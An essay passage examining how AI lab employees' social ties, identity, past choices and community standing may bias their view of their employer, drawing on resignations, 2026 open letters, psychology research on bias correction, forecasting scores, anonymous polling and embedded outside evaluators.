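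Someone who wants to justify resigning may come to think worse of everything about the company, even where she has learned nothing new. Sharma, however, praised his colleagues' kindness and willingness to make difficult decisions, and said he was proud of his work there, which included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. Zarkesh also still admires his former colleagues' motives. Neither letter proves that its author was unbiased, since people may be polite about former colleagues for other reasons, but someone who needed to condemn the company would have written a harsher one.

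A larger study could compare people who resigned in protest with people who left because a partner found work abroad. Both groups would lose daily contact with colleagues and hear more outside opinions, but only the protesters would have left because of a judgment about the lab that they might then want to defend. Self-justification would be a poor explanation for why people become more critical after leaving if both groups' opinions fell by the same amount, and a better one if the protesters' opinions fell much further, provided the two groups had learned similar things. The study would need to compare changes in opinion, because the protesters would have started out more critical.

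### People who changed their minds and stayed

A person who reverses a judgement but stays at the company has to admit the mistake to colleagues who may still disagree. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever did this at least twice.

OpenAI began with a commitment to share its research. In March 2023, Sutskever told The Verge that this had been a mistake, saying, "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that it makes no sense to give away something as powerful as the AI OpenAI hoped to build. The admission seems to have had little downside for him, since the company had already become more secretive and had competitors to worry about.

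His second reversal had much more serious consequences for him. That November, three days after voting to dismiss Sam Altman, he wrote, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," and signed the staff letter. He lost his board seat when Altman returned, and left the company the following May.

Even in Sutskever's case, it is unclear how much his judgement of Altman had changed. In a deposition that became public in 2025, he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and described a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct that he had sent to the independent directors before the vote. In his apology, he expressed regret for the harm to OpenAI but did not withdraw the memo's criticisms.

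Altman has also admitted a mistake while running the company. In January 2025, he wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing models openly. Sutskever had concluded almost the opposite two years earlier. Altman kept his job, and OpenAI released models with downloadable weights that August. By then, openness also had commercial appeal, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had won wide attention with a strong open model.

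Zarkesh points to policy reversals at Anthropic. For example, the company decided to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement under which it keeps none of a business customer's data, and then changed its mind. He thinks it gave up a safety policy because of competition.

These cases show that founders and companies can publicly abandon earlier judgements, but most of the reversals suited the company's interests at the time. It is much harder to find anyone who publicly concluded that their lab does more harm than good and then kept working there. Identity and past choices may prevent employees from reaching that conclusion. But those who do reach it have good reasons to resign or keep quiet, so public examples would be rare even if many employees could change their minds.

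## Which way standing in the AI safety community pushes

Ruth would hate to lose the respect of the wider AI safety community, as well as that of her colleagues. Members of that community fund research like hers, discuss her papers and might hire her if she left. Her colleagues mostly reward her for approving of the lab, but it is harder to say what the community rewards, because its members disagree about labs.

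Evan Hubinger's reply to Jacob Coxon in September could have pleased both his colleagues and AI safety campaigners. He backed Coxon's warning and also wrote, in a post that Newton quotes, "I believe Anthropic is trying its best". He may well have meant all of it, since he had given similar warnings for years and guessed in a 2022 talk that an AI would kill us if it thought it could. But an employee who only wanted to stay on good terms with both groups might have written much the same post.

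### Members who want lab work to carry a stigma

About four years ago, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum asked why they kept meeting people at community events who made AI more powerful or sold it. Many effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, considered this work extremely harmful. The contributor thought people should therefore lose status for doing it, as they would for lobbying for the nuclear arms industry. Social pressure from people the contributor admired had helped persuade them to become vegan, so they expected it to work on AI researchers too.

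Others replied that shunning lab staff would turn them against alignment work, and that if careful people quit, labs would replace them with less careful ones. Someone also pointed out that top machine-learning researchers have their own social circles, where effective altruists' opinions count for little. If so, stigma has the least effect on its main targets. Ruth cares what the community thinks of her, but Dev, who maintains the billing system, may never hear that it disapproves.

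Supporters of stigma also disagree about who deserves it. One participant in a LessWrong discussion wanted to lower the prestige of lab jobs because campaigners have no power over the salaries and shares. Another agreed about people who build frontier systems but did not want to punish everyone associated with them. A contributor to *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* thought that making models more powerful "seems morally wrong" for engineers with plenty of other options, but that some useful safety jobs exist only inside labs. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* rejects safety jobs as well, arguing that no major lab can notice when its efforts are failing and that people who join one probably won't either.

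Moderate critics of AI labs respect Ruth's interpretability research, while stricter critics consider it shameful. Her standing with the moderates depends on safety work being sharply different from the rest of what her lab does, so she has a reason to believe that it is.

Stigma could also make Omar less critical of the lab. If her friends stop inviting her to dinner, she will spend more evenings with colleagues and have less to lose by disappointing those friends.

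Criticism of Anthropic within the community has become harsher. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". On the day the company's shares began trading in November, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI that builds better AI.

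### Members who admire lab work

The same community gives lab employees prestige. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* says that the work is arguably more prestigious than it used to be, that former lab employees have good prospects, and that many kinds of people respect their opinions. The community can also seem to recommend lab jobs. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* criticizes 80,000 Hours for describing lab jobs on its job board as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, including jobs that helped labs grow commercially. 80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs after the author complained.

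Critics can lose respect too. When someone published a long list of Anthropic's alleged misdeeds on LessWrong, one reader agreed that such evidence was worth collecting but thought the list was written mainly to lower trust in the company. The reader expected much of it to be uncharitable, partly because of the critic's earlier posts. A lab employee who values a reputation for fairness has reason to be careful about joining such criticism.

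People who criticise a lab after leaving it can have both the prestige of having worked there and the respect of its opponents. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who report concerns at AI companies, estimates that he risked about $2 million in shares, or 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He later helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop, and people in the AI safety community follow his forecasts closely.

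The community's influence on Ruth may therefore depend on whether she plans to stay. While she works at the lab, her access and her friendships with other safety staff are worth more if she stays on good terms with the lab. Once she decides to leave, strong criticism could win her an audience that a quiet exit would not. This may be another reason why people rarely call their lab harmful while still working there.

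### Whether working with labs improves judgement

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spends much of his time trying to persuade AI companies to adopt fairly cheap safety measures. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (Shlegeris, 2025), he calls people who do this moderates, and people who campaign for costly restrictions on AI radicals. He agreed with a criticism he had often heard, that moderates become too friendly to the companies, but argued that the work also greatly helps their judgement.

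The advantage comes from the audience. Shlegeris mostly argues with lab staff who know a lot about AI and how their company works. They notice if he bluffs and can challenge a weak step in an argument, and he expects to change his mind because of what they tell him. He also makes specific requests, so he can see whether a company that claims to agree with him acts on that. Radicals usually address politicians and the public, who know less about the subject and may not listen for long. Shlegeris thinks this gives radicals less reason to be careful, and that many have become sloppy and repeat their side's slogans.

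Shlegeris did not claim that this makes moderates right about strategy. He also works outside the labs, and thinks working inside one carries substantial risks to a person's judgement. Ruth has the same well-informed audience, but her job also depends on it.

One commenter objected that an intelligent audience may still be the wrong one. Lab staff would quickly correct Omar if he misunderstood how a model works, but they would be less help if he wrongly assumed that the lab must keep building models, since most of them assume it too. Another commenter noted that a physicist would get nearly all the benefits on Shlegeris's list, and get them to a greater degree. That suggests these benefits come from talking to experts, whatever one's strategy.

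Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, made the broader charge that people around Open Philanthropy had chosen beliefs that sounded reasonable to one another. His examples were a forecast from around 2021 that gave 2050 as the median date for human-level AI, and Joe Carlsmith's estimate of a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. In his view, people who follow the evidence end up looking extreme, because what is true doesn't depend on what their peers find reasonable.

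Others replied that Shlegeris was defending moderate strategies, which people can pursue while holding alarming beliefs. Yudkowsky had also mocked an 80 per cent figure in Carlsmith's report, describing it as the chance that anyone would try to build a particular kind of AI system. They pointed out that it was the chance that there would be strong incentives to build one, and he accepted the correction. Another participant said that people who predicted events correctly deserve credit, but that calling the answer obvious afterwards adds no further evidence.

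Carlsmith made his estimate years before joining Anthropic, and he had raised it to double digits by the time he took the job. If Yudkowsky is right about the original estimate, the safety community rather than a lab pushed it down, which means the community can reward people for sounding calm as well as for sounding alarmed.

### The comparison with Supreme Court justices

Another commenter thought Shlegeris had underrated friendship, because the better you know people, the more cognitive dissonance you have to overcome to see what they do as harmful. The commenter compared this to regulators coming to favour the industries they oversee, and to US Supreme Court justices appointed by Republican presidents, who tend to become more liberal as they age. One explanation for the justices' shift is that they live in Washington, where most of their friends are liberal. Richard Nixon wondered whether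 Harry Blackmun, whom he appointed, could resist the city's cocktail parties. Blackmun later became one of the court's most liberal members.

Research supports the claim that justices change, but gives less support to the explanation that Washington's social life changes them. In *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (2007), Lee Epstein, Andrew Martin and colleagues found that almost every justice since the 1930s had moved, but some went left, some went right, and some changed direction more than once. If social life were the main cause, we would expect more of them to have moved the same way.

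In an article published the same year, the law professor Michael Dorf looked at Republican appointees since Nixon's presidency. Those who had previously worked in the federal executive branch stayed conservative, while those without that experience moved left. Many of the first group already knew Washington well, so being there may have changed them less. But presidents may also have known more about what those candidates believed. Neither study looked at who the justices' friends were.

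Ruth also differs from a justice because she has two sets of friends who may want different things from her. If her views drift towards those of the people around her, the direction depends on whom she sees most, which for most employees is probably their colleagues.

Moderates outside the labs may face a weaker form of this pressure. One person replied to the commenter, saying they mostly met safety researchers, who generally aren't doing harm, and so had less need to think badly of their friends. The same person conceded that working with colleagues who make models more powerful might impair the safety researchers' judgement, and that the researchers could pass this on to others.

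### Two open letters

Lab employees signed two large open letters in 2026, and the share who signed anonymously gives some idea of how much they thought speaking publicly would harm them.

In February, the Pentagon wanted permission to use AI models for mass surveillance within the United States and for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic refused. Employees of Google and OpenAI then signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to refuse too. The organisers verified signatures but let people remain anonymous. More than 160 people from Google and 40 from OpenAI had signed when Axios first reported on the letter in *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. The total later reached nearly 900 according to Fortune (2026), or nearly a thousand according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

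When only hundreds of people had signed the letter, Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported that about half of them were anonymous. The share may have changed as more people signed.

The figure for *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement on tools for slowing AI development, is more reliable because it comes from the list of signatories itself. A copy saved on 28 July has 1,134 entries, of which 267 (24 per cent) are anonymous.

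| | February letter | July statement |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | The signatories' own employers | The US government |
| Request | Refuse the Pentagon's demands now | Help develop tools that could slow AI later |
| Main employers | Google, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Company leaders | Negotiating with the Pentagon | Several signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Anonymous | About half, early on | 24 per cent |

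An employee who signed in February was telling her bosses how to handle a powerful customer. In July, she could add her name below those of Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. That difference alone could explain why more people hid their names in February, but some may have worried more about the government than about their employer. For instance, a foreign engineer on a work visa might not want to oppose the Pentagon under their own name.

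The letters also drew on different workforces. Anthropic employees made up 47 per cent of the July list and could not sign the February one. It would be fairer to compare only Google and OpenAI staff, who supplied 521 of the July signatures. Even if all 267 anonymous signatories had worked at those two companies, 51 per cent of the companies' signatures would have been anonymous. Some worked at Anthropic and Meta, so the share was lower, but the totals don't show by how much.

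### What an anonymous signature reveals

A person who signs a letter anonymously supports it but would rather some people didn't know. The share of anonymous signatures is therefore a rough guide to how much signatories think speaking openly would hurt them. It is a poor measure of how many employees agree with the letter.

Suppose 400 people at each of two labs agree with a letter. At the first lab, the bosses like the letter, and 90 people sign by name and 30 anonymously. At the second, the bosses dislike it, and 50 sign by name and 50 anonymously. The anonymous share of signatures is 25 per cent at the first lab and 50 per cent at the second, even though the same number of people agree at each. The first lab's share would also be 25 per cent if only 120 of its employees agreed and all of them signed.

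An anonymous signature can be as good evidence of belief as a named one. When the chief executive has signed, an employee may add her name to look like a good colleague or to impress friends in the AI safety community. An anonymous signatory gets neither benefit. During OpenAI's 2023 crisis, when staff phoned one another at night to collect signatures, withholding a name may have taken more courage than giving it.

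Anonymous signatures can make it easier for others to speak. The February signatories wrote that the Pentagon's strategy of dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand". If Ruth learns that 200 verified colleagues agree with her, she has less to fear from signing by name, even if she doesn't know who they are.

### Who signed in July, and who wanted more

Anthropic's staff signed the July statement at a much higher rate than staff at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes estimates from the evening of 28 July that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. These estimates are rough because the employee counts come from LinkedIn.

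The AI safety community may be part of the reason, since Anthropic has hired so many people from it. But signing could have pleased an Anthropic employee's bosses as well as her friends outside the company. The low totals don't show that the other 90 per cent of Anthropic's staff disagreed, because the statement had only just come out.

Mowshowitz, who endorsed the statement, thought it went about as far as it could without losing important signatories. The statement does not mention extinction, for example. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, called it decent "by the standards of 2024" but said it still played down the danger. He compared the signatories to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse and begin a joint statement by praising what the bridge could do for commuters.

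Ruth could therefore sign and still disappoint people like Soares. To satisfy them, she would have to say things that many other signatories would not. Some employees also have followers who dislike any talk of slowing down. One OpenAI employee who signed promised "accelerationist followers" (people who want AI to advance as fast as possible) that the employee would fight to keep any pause from lasting forever.

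### What Coxon gave up and what he gained

Jacob Coxon signed the July statement by name while he worked at Anthropic, and resigned six weeks later. He did research on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and was not on the safety staff.

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said that he left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares vested. So he had no Anthropic shares whose value he might want to protect or raise. He still had shares in OpenAI, which could gain if Anthropic lost customers or staff, but he had accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

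He also had less to lose socially than Ruth would, because he had had only four months to make friends at Anthropic and had no long record of defending it. The theories of identity and past choices predict that someone in his position will find it easier to leave. His case fits them, though a single resignation can't show that they are right.

His comments to Axios were milder than the post that made him famous. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought that people at the company were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pushing ahead, much as Shaya Zarkesh later argued. His claim that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly therefore rested more on the race than on any broken safety rule he had seen.

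Coxon gave up shares, but he gained a huge audience. His post had 159 million views within days, according to Newton, and in November he spoke at the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters. He could hardly have predicted this attention, and there is no good reason to think he resigned for it. Outsiders will find it harder to rule out that motive for employees who resign after him, because those employees can expect an audience.

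### The colleagues who agreed with him

Hubinger's reply received another 41 million views. Samuel Marks wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building partly for commercial reasons and partly because they fear less responsible competitors. He added that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", Nolan reported.

Agreeing with Coxon was probably not very risky at Anthropic. The blogger paddo (2026) writes in *I Agree With Jacob* that Dario Amodei himself said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building. Newton wrote two days after the resignation that Hubinger still led alignment science at the company. There are no public reports that Anthropic punished either man, but companies can show displeasure privately, such as by leaving someone out of a meeting.

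Some people outside the company were angry. The computer scientist and author Cal Newport responded in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, whose title continues "This Is Not Okay". He found the colleagues' replies more shocking than the resignation. Members of the AI safety community, by contrast, usually see a lab employee who admits the danger as being honest about something the community already believed.

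These reactions suggest that standing in the community makes it easier for staff to be frank about the dangers of AI, at least at Anthropic, where the bosses say similar things. An employee writing "Coxon is right, and Anthropic should stop" while intending to stay in the job would be a much better test of whether standing also makes staff more willing to criticise their employer.

### A survey without results

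Without such cases, the best evidence would be a confidential survey of staff at several labs. AIWI has run one, and Coventry University's ethics board approved the questions. AIWI invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer a five-minute set of questions and an optional ten-minute set. The questions covered whether employees knew of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and where staff can take them.

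AIWI promised a report but does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, so the number of respondents and their answers are unknown. It has published a collection of 22 whistleblower cases with widely varying outcomes, and notes that some of the people stayed at their companies and others founded new organisations. It has also summarised 16 anonymous cases from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI between March 2025 and February 2026. These cases can show what happens to people who speak up, but not how many others decided not to.

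The survey could help with that, within limits. People with a concern may be more likely to take part than people without one. Every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works, and AIWI can't fully check that an anonymous respondent works at a lab. It plans to use trivia that only insiders would know and to look for odd patterns in how people complete the form. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on the survey page but also says there that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which might put off the cautious employees it most needs to hear from.

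The listed topics also don't include whether staff think their employer is good for the world. If Ruth answered, AIWI might learn that she fears her manager's reaction to a complaint about a skipped test, but it wouldn't learn whether her friends at the lab or Omar's friends outside it influence her view of the lab more.

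## Whether these stakes can be corrected for

If Ruth's friends and past choices have made her too kind to her lab, she needs to correct her own view of it. An outsider who hears her praise the lab has to decide how much to discount what she says. The lab has to make good decisions about its models even if most of the people making those decisions are biased.

These tasks differ in how much anyone has to know about Ruth's mind. To correct her belief, she needs some idea of how biased it is. An outsider needs only a rough idea of how often people in her position would praise a harmful lab. The lab could make good decisions without making anyone less biased, for example by giving a decision to someone with less at stake.

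### What Ruth would need in order to correct herself

In 1994, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out four conditions for correcting an unwanted influence on one's judgement. People have to notice the influence, want to remove it, know which way and how hard it pushes them, and have enough control over their thinking to adjust for it. Wilson and Brekke doubted that people often meet all four.

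No study has tested these conditions on lab employees, so the entries below are estimates based on research about other people and on what a few employees have said.

| Stake | Does Ruth notice it? | Does she want to remove it? | Does she know its direction and size? | Can she adjust for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends at work | Often, in general terms | Partly, because loyalty also seems like a virtue | It usually favours the lab, unless her team falls out with it. Size unknown | She can judge the lab separately from her friends, but they still supply most of her news |
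| Identity | Seldom, because it feels like caring about the world | Yes, but she could lose her sense of purpose | It favours the lab's overall effect. Its influence on her view of the lab's conduct is unclear | With difficulty, because she judges the lab by the same values |
| Standing in the AI safety community | Easily in what she posts, less easily in what she believes | Usually | It depends on whom she wants to impress and whether she plans to stay | She can form an opinion before discussing it |
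| Past choices | Seldom, because her reasons for joining still seem good | Yes, but admitting a mistake is painful | It favours the lab while she stays and counts against it once she resigns. Size unknown | She can imagine having turned the job down, but has to guess what she would then think |

Ruth does worst at judging the direction and size of a bias. An employee can sincerely say that friendship affects her judgement without knowing whether it has added two points or thirty to her estimate.

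Control is also harder than it looks. Ruth can easily lower a number she has written down, but she can't simply choose to stop finding her friends' arguments persuasive, and she can't adjust for a report she never read because nobody at work mentioned it.

Sometimes people can avoid the influence instead. A teacher who might favour some students can cover the names on their essays, and then it doesn't matter how biased she is. Ruth could do something similar with narrow questions. A friend could take ten incident reports from her lab and its rivals, remove the companies' names, and ask her to rate how serious each incident was. She couldn't form a view of her lab's overall effect this way, because she would have to know which lab she was judging.

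### How a correction can go wrong

Suppose Ruth, if unbiased, would put the chance that her lab does more good than harm at 50 per cent, but her stakes raise her estimate to 70. If she subtracts 10 points to correct for them, her error falls from 20 points to 10. If she subtracts 35, she ends up at 35 per cent and her error is 15 points, which is still an improvement. But if she subtracts 50, she ends up at 20 per cent and her error grows to 30 points.

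In general, subtracting *c* points from an estimate with an upward bias of *b* leaves an error of |*b* − *c*|. This is smaller than the original error only if

0 < *c* < 2*b*.

If an estimate is 20 points too high, subtracting anything less than 40 points brings it closer to the truth, while subtracting more increases the error. Adjusting in the wrong direction always increases the error. So someone who is sure of the direction can be quite wrong about the size of the bias and still improve the estimate, and a small correction is the safest.

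Ruth often can't be sure of the direction. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that her stakes have added 20 points to her estimate and a 40 per cent chance that they have taken 20 away. On average, they have added only 4 points. One way to compare corrections is by their average squared error, which penalises large mistakes heavily:

| Correction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 400 |
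| Subtract 4 | 384 |
| Subtract 20 | 640 |

Subtracting 4 points is the best she can do by this measure, and it hardly helps. If she assumes the likelier direction and subtracts the full 20, she does much worse than if she had left her estimate alone.

An employee could notice one stake and miss another. Suppose her friendships at the lab add 15 points to her estimate of it, and her wish to impress the lab's critics takes 15 away. The two cancel out, so her estimate is right by luck. If she notices only the friendships and corrects for them, she will be 15 points too harsh.

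The psychologists Duane Wegener and Richard Petty argued that people correct their judgments according to their own theories of what has biased them. In experiments they published in 1995, participants rated one set of things and then another, and the researchers asked some participants not to let the first ratings affect the second. Those who expected the first set to raise their later ratings lowered those ratings, and those who expected the opposite raised them. People can therefore add a bias if their theory is wrong or if nothing had biased them.

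Ruth probably got her idea of how she is biased from other people. If she reads mostly LessWrong, she may believe that lab jobs make people complacent, and correct by becoming more critical. If she listens mostly to colleagues, she may worry more that online critics have made her too gloomy, and correct by becoming less critical. Either correction would feel like independent thinking, but it would bring her views closer to those of a group whose opinion she values.

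### Knowing about bias is little protection

In 2002, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named the bias blind spot. In one of their studies, Stanford students compared themselves with their peers on various traits, and most rated themselves better than average. The researchers then told those students that people tend to do this and asked whether it had affected their own ratings. Only 24 per cent said they had rated themselves too favourably, while 63 per cent said their ratings were accurate and 13 per cent thought they had been too modest.

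Intelligence doesn't seem to help people see their own biases. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) gave 482 undergraduates a set of classic problems on which people make predictable mistakes, and asked how likely they and other students were to make each mistake. Students who scored higher on tests of ability and careful thinking had at least as strong a tendency as everyone else to see themselves as less biased than others. Students who recognised that they were as biased as other people made the mistakes about as often as those who didn't.

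An employee who readily admits to bias may therefore be no less biased than one who denies it. But these problems mostly tested errors where nobody had a stake in the answer, such as relying too much on an irrelevant number. Someone who admits that friendship affects her judgement might at least ask for help. In a 2015 study by Irene Scopelliti and colleagues, people with larger blind spots paid less attention to advice and learned less from training to reduce bias. Only one of 661 people in that research said they were more biased than average.

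### Considering the opposite

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that imagining the opposite result reduced bias more than trying to be fair. In an experiment published in 1984, they showed students who supported or opposed the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Students who weren't told how to evaluate the studies thought the one that agreed with them was better, and became more extreme in their views. Asking students to be as objective as a judge or juror made little difference. The researchers told a third group to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had found the opposite. Those students evaluated the studies much more evenly and did not become more extreme.

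Ruth never checked the flattering report for errors. She could ask whether she would have accepted its methods if they had produced a damning result. She could also ask what she would think of a decision if a rival had made it, or imagine that her incentives were reversed and she would lose friends by staying at the lab. These questions are most useful for evidence she already has.

Attempts to correct for these stakes can also backfire. In experiments by Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002), some people had to list two ways an event could have turned out differently, and others had to list ten. Listing ten was difficult, and people took the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome had been likely all along. An employee who tries to list ten ways her lab could be doing harm and gets stuck after four may feel reassured, even though those four could be enough to condemn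 it.

### Self-affirmation and training

Another idea is to make unwelcome evidence less threatening. In self-affirmation exercises, people write about something they value, such as their family, before they read evidence against their views. Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele reported in 2000 that this made people more open to evidence that challenged their opinion of the death penalty. If the exercise worked at labs, an employee who had just written about being a good parent would find it easier to consider that her work might be doing harm.

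Later results were disappointing. In 2022, Benjamin Lyons and colleagues brought together studies by separate research teams that had tested various self-affirmation exercises on political topics. The exercises had little effect on people's policy opinions, factual beliefs, belief in conspiracy theories or dislike of the other party. Lab employees might respond differently, but there is no good reason to expect it.

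Training has worked better. In two experiments published in 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues had people play a computer game that gave them practice and feedback on several common biases. Their bias fell by about a third immediately afterwards and was still about a quarter lower two or three months later. An instructional video had a smaller effect.

Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge then tested the training on 290 graduate students who did not know that anyone was measuring its effect. The students had to decide, in a business case, whether a racing team should compete despite a history of engine failures. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after take-off in 1986. The students' timetables determined whether they had the training before or after the case. Those who had it before were 29 per cent less likely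 to choose the inferior option, which most people reach by looking only for evidence that supports their first idea.

That decision looks a lot like one about releasing a risky AI model. But the students had no friends on the racing team and hadn't spent three years telling people that it was careful. Training can teach Ruth to look for evidence against a hypothesis, but it may help less when she would lose something by finding that evidence.

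### Outsiders can also overcorrect

A listener who tries to allow for Ruth's stakes has the same trouble judging which way they bias her and by how much. In 1998, Petty, Wegener and Paul White gave people an argument from either a likeable or an unpleasant source, and told some of them not to let their opinion of the source affect their judgement. People who had thought hard about the argument were not favouring the likeable source to begin with, so when they tried to correct for such a bias, they found the unpleasant source more persuasive. Someone who already judges lab employees' arguments on their merits could make the same mistake by discounting those arguments because of where the employees work.

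Listeners can also correct too little. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was too high suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know this, and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

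Disclosing a conflict may have made the advisers feel freer to exaggerate. But they knew they were exaggerating, while an employee biased by friendship usually doesn't know that she is. Her disclosure is more likely to cause trouble by making her and her audience think the problem is solved.

### Conditions written in advance

If people can't reliably sense their own bias, they can look for remedies that don't depend on sensing it. One is to commit to a standard before knowing what it implies. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) asked people to evaluate a man or a woman for police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other well educated, and participants tended to rate whichever quality the man had as more important. Participants who had to choose their criteria before learning the candidates' sex did not favour the man.

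Ruth could make a similar mistake with her reasons for staying. When her lab publishes good research, she may decide that research is what matters, and when it stops publishing, she may decide that influence over governments matters more. Before joining Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith recorded his views and named one condition for leaving. Conditions work best if someone else can tell whether they have been met, as with "I will leave if the lab releases a model that failed one of its own danger tests, unless an outside evaluator has approved the release." If Ruth instead writes "I will leave if the lab stops taking safety seriously," she can decide later what "seriously" means.

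She can still rewrite the condition, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. Sometimes she would be right to, since a condition can turn out to be badly designed. If friends outside the lab have a copy, she will at least have to explain the change to them.

### Keeping score

Forecasts can supply what Ruth lacks most, which is a measure of the direction and size of her bias. She gives a probability, *p*, for an event, and later scores it with

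(*p* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If she gives a 10 per cent chance that her lab will release its next model before finishing the planned tests, and the lab does so, she scores 0.81. If Omar said 60 per cent, he scores 0.16.

A single forecast is weak evidence of bias, but a long record can reveal a pattern. Suppose Ruth forecasts 20 possible failures at her own lab and 20 at rival labs, giving them average chances of 20 per cent and 40 per cent respectively. Eight in each group then happen. Her average forecast was right for the rivals and 20 points too low for her own lab, so she has a reason to raise her forecasts by roughly that much on similar questions about her lab. She should be cautious, because with only 20 questions the share of failures that happen could easily be 10 points higher or lower by chance.

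From 2005, Google let employees trade in internal prediction markets, where prices reflect how likely traders think an event is. Bo Cowgill, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz found in 2009 that prices were too high for outcomes that were good for Google, especially when new employees were trading and on days when the company's shares had risen. People who sat near each other also tended to make similar trades. Both the share price and nearby colleagues seem to have affected what employees expected. Cowgill and Zitzewitz later found that the errors generally shrank over time, partly because experienced traders bet against them.

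Most of those questions were about things like product launches and sales. Ruth will never get a score for her opinion of the lab's overall effect, so she can only use her record on smaller questions as a clue to how far to trust that opinion.

### Anonymous polls

A lab's leaders can't use what employees know if the employees are afraid to tell them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, they wrote that OpenAI's mission had been "central to our lives", that its handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that staff no longer knew which conduct was acceptable. This is their side of the dispute, but employees who believe it will be careful about what they put in a staff survey.

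Pollsters have a way to protect people even from whoever runs the survey. Suppose Ruth's lab asks 200 employees whether they have seen anyone skip a safety test in the past year. Each privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer yes whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly. Nobody can tell what a particular yes means. But if *t* is the true share who have seen a skipped test, the expected share of yes answers is

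*y* = 0.5 + 0.5*t*,

so *t* = 2*y* − 1. If 116 of the 200 say yes, *y* is 58 per cent and the estimate of *t* is 16 per cent. The coin tosses make the estimate less precise, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. That would be too rough for a small team, but a lab with 5,000 employees could get a useful answer.

Polls work best on questions about what people have seen, since the coin can't remove bias from opinions they sincerely hold.

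### Time away

Shaya Zarkesh understood how biased he had been only after leaving Anthropic, so a break might help other employees see their own bias without resigning. Three months at a university would give Ruth new colleagues and fewer reminders of what her old ones think. But she would still have her past choices to defend, and if she expected to return, she would still want her friends at the lab to respect her. No trials seem to have tested whether such breaks change what lab employees believe.

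American regulators have long encouraged banks to make employees in sensitive jobs take two weeks off in a row, because someone else then has to do the work and may discover fraud. A lab could similarly have someone who doesn't know Ruth's team run her safety tests for two weeks each year. That person might notice that the team has stopped doing a check the written procedure requires, even if everyone on the team sincerely believes the check is unnecessary.

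### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside a company with some of the access its staff have. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators and compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Sam Altman then promised the same at OpenAI.

Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The team of six got company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto the team's conclusions but can make them remove some sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares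 in a company they evaluate.

METR's staff had been at Anthropic since August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and about fifteen staff interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

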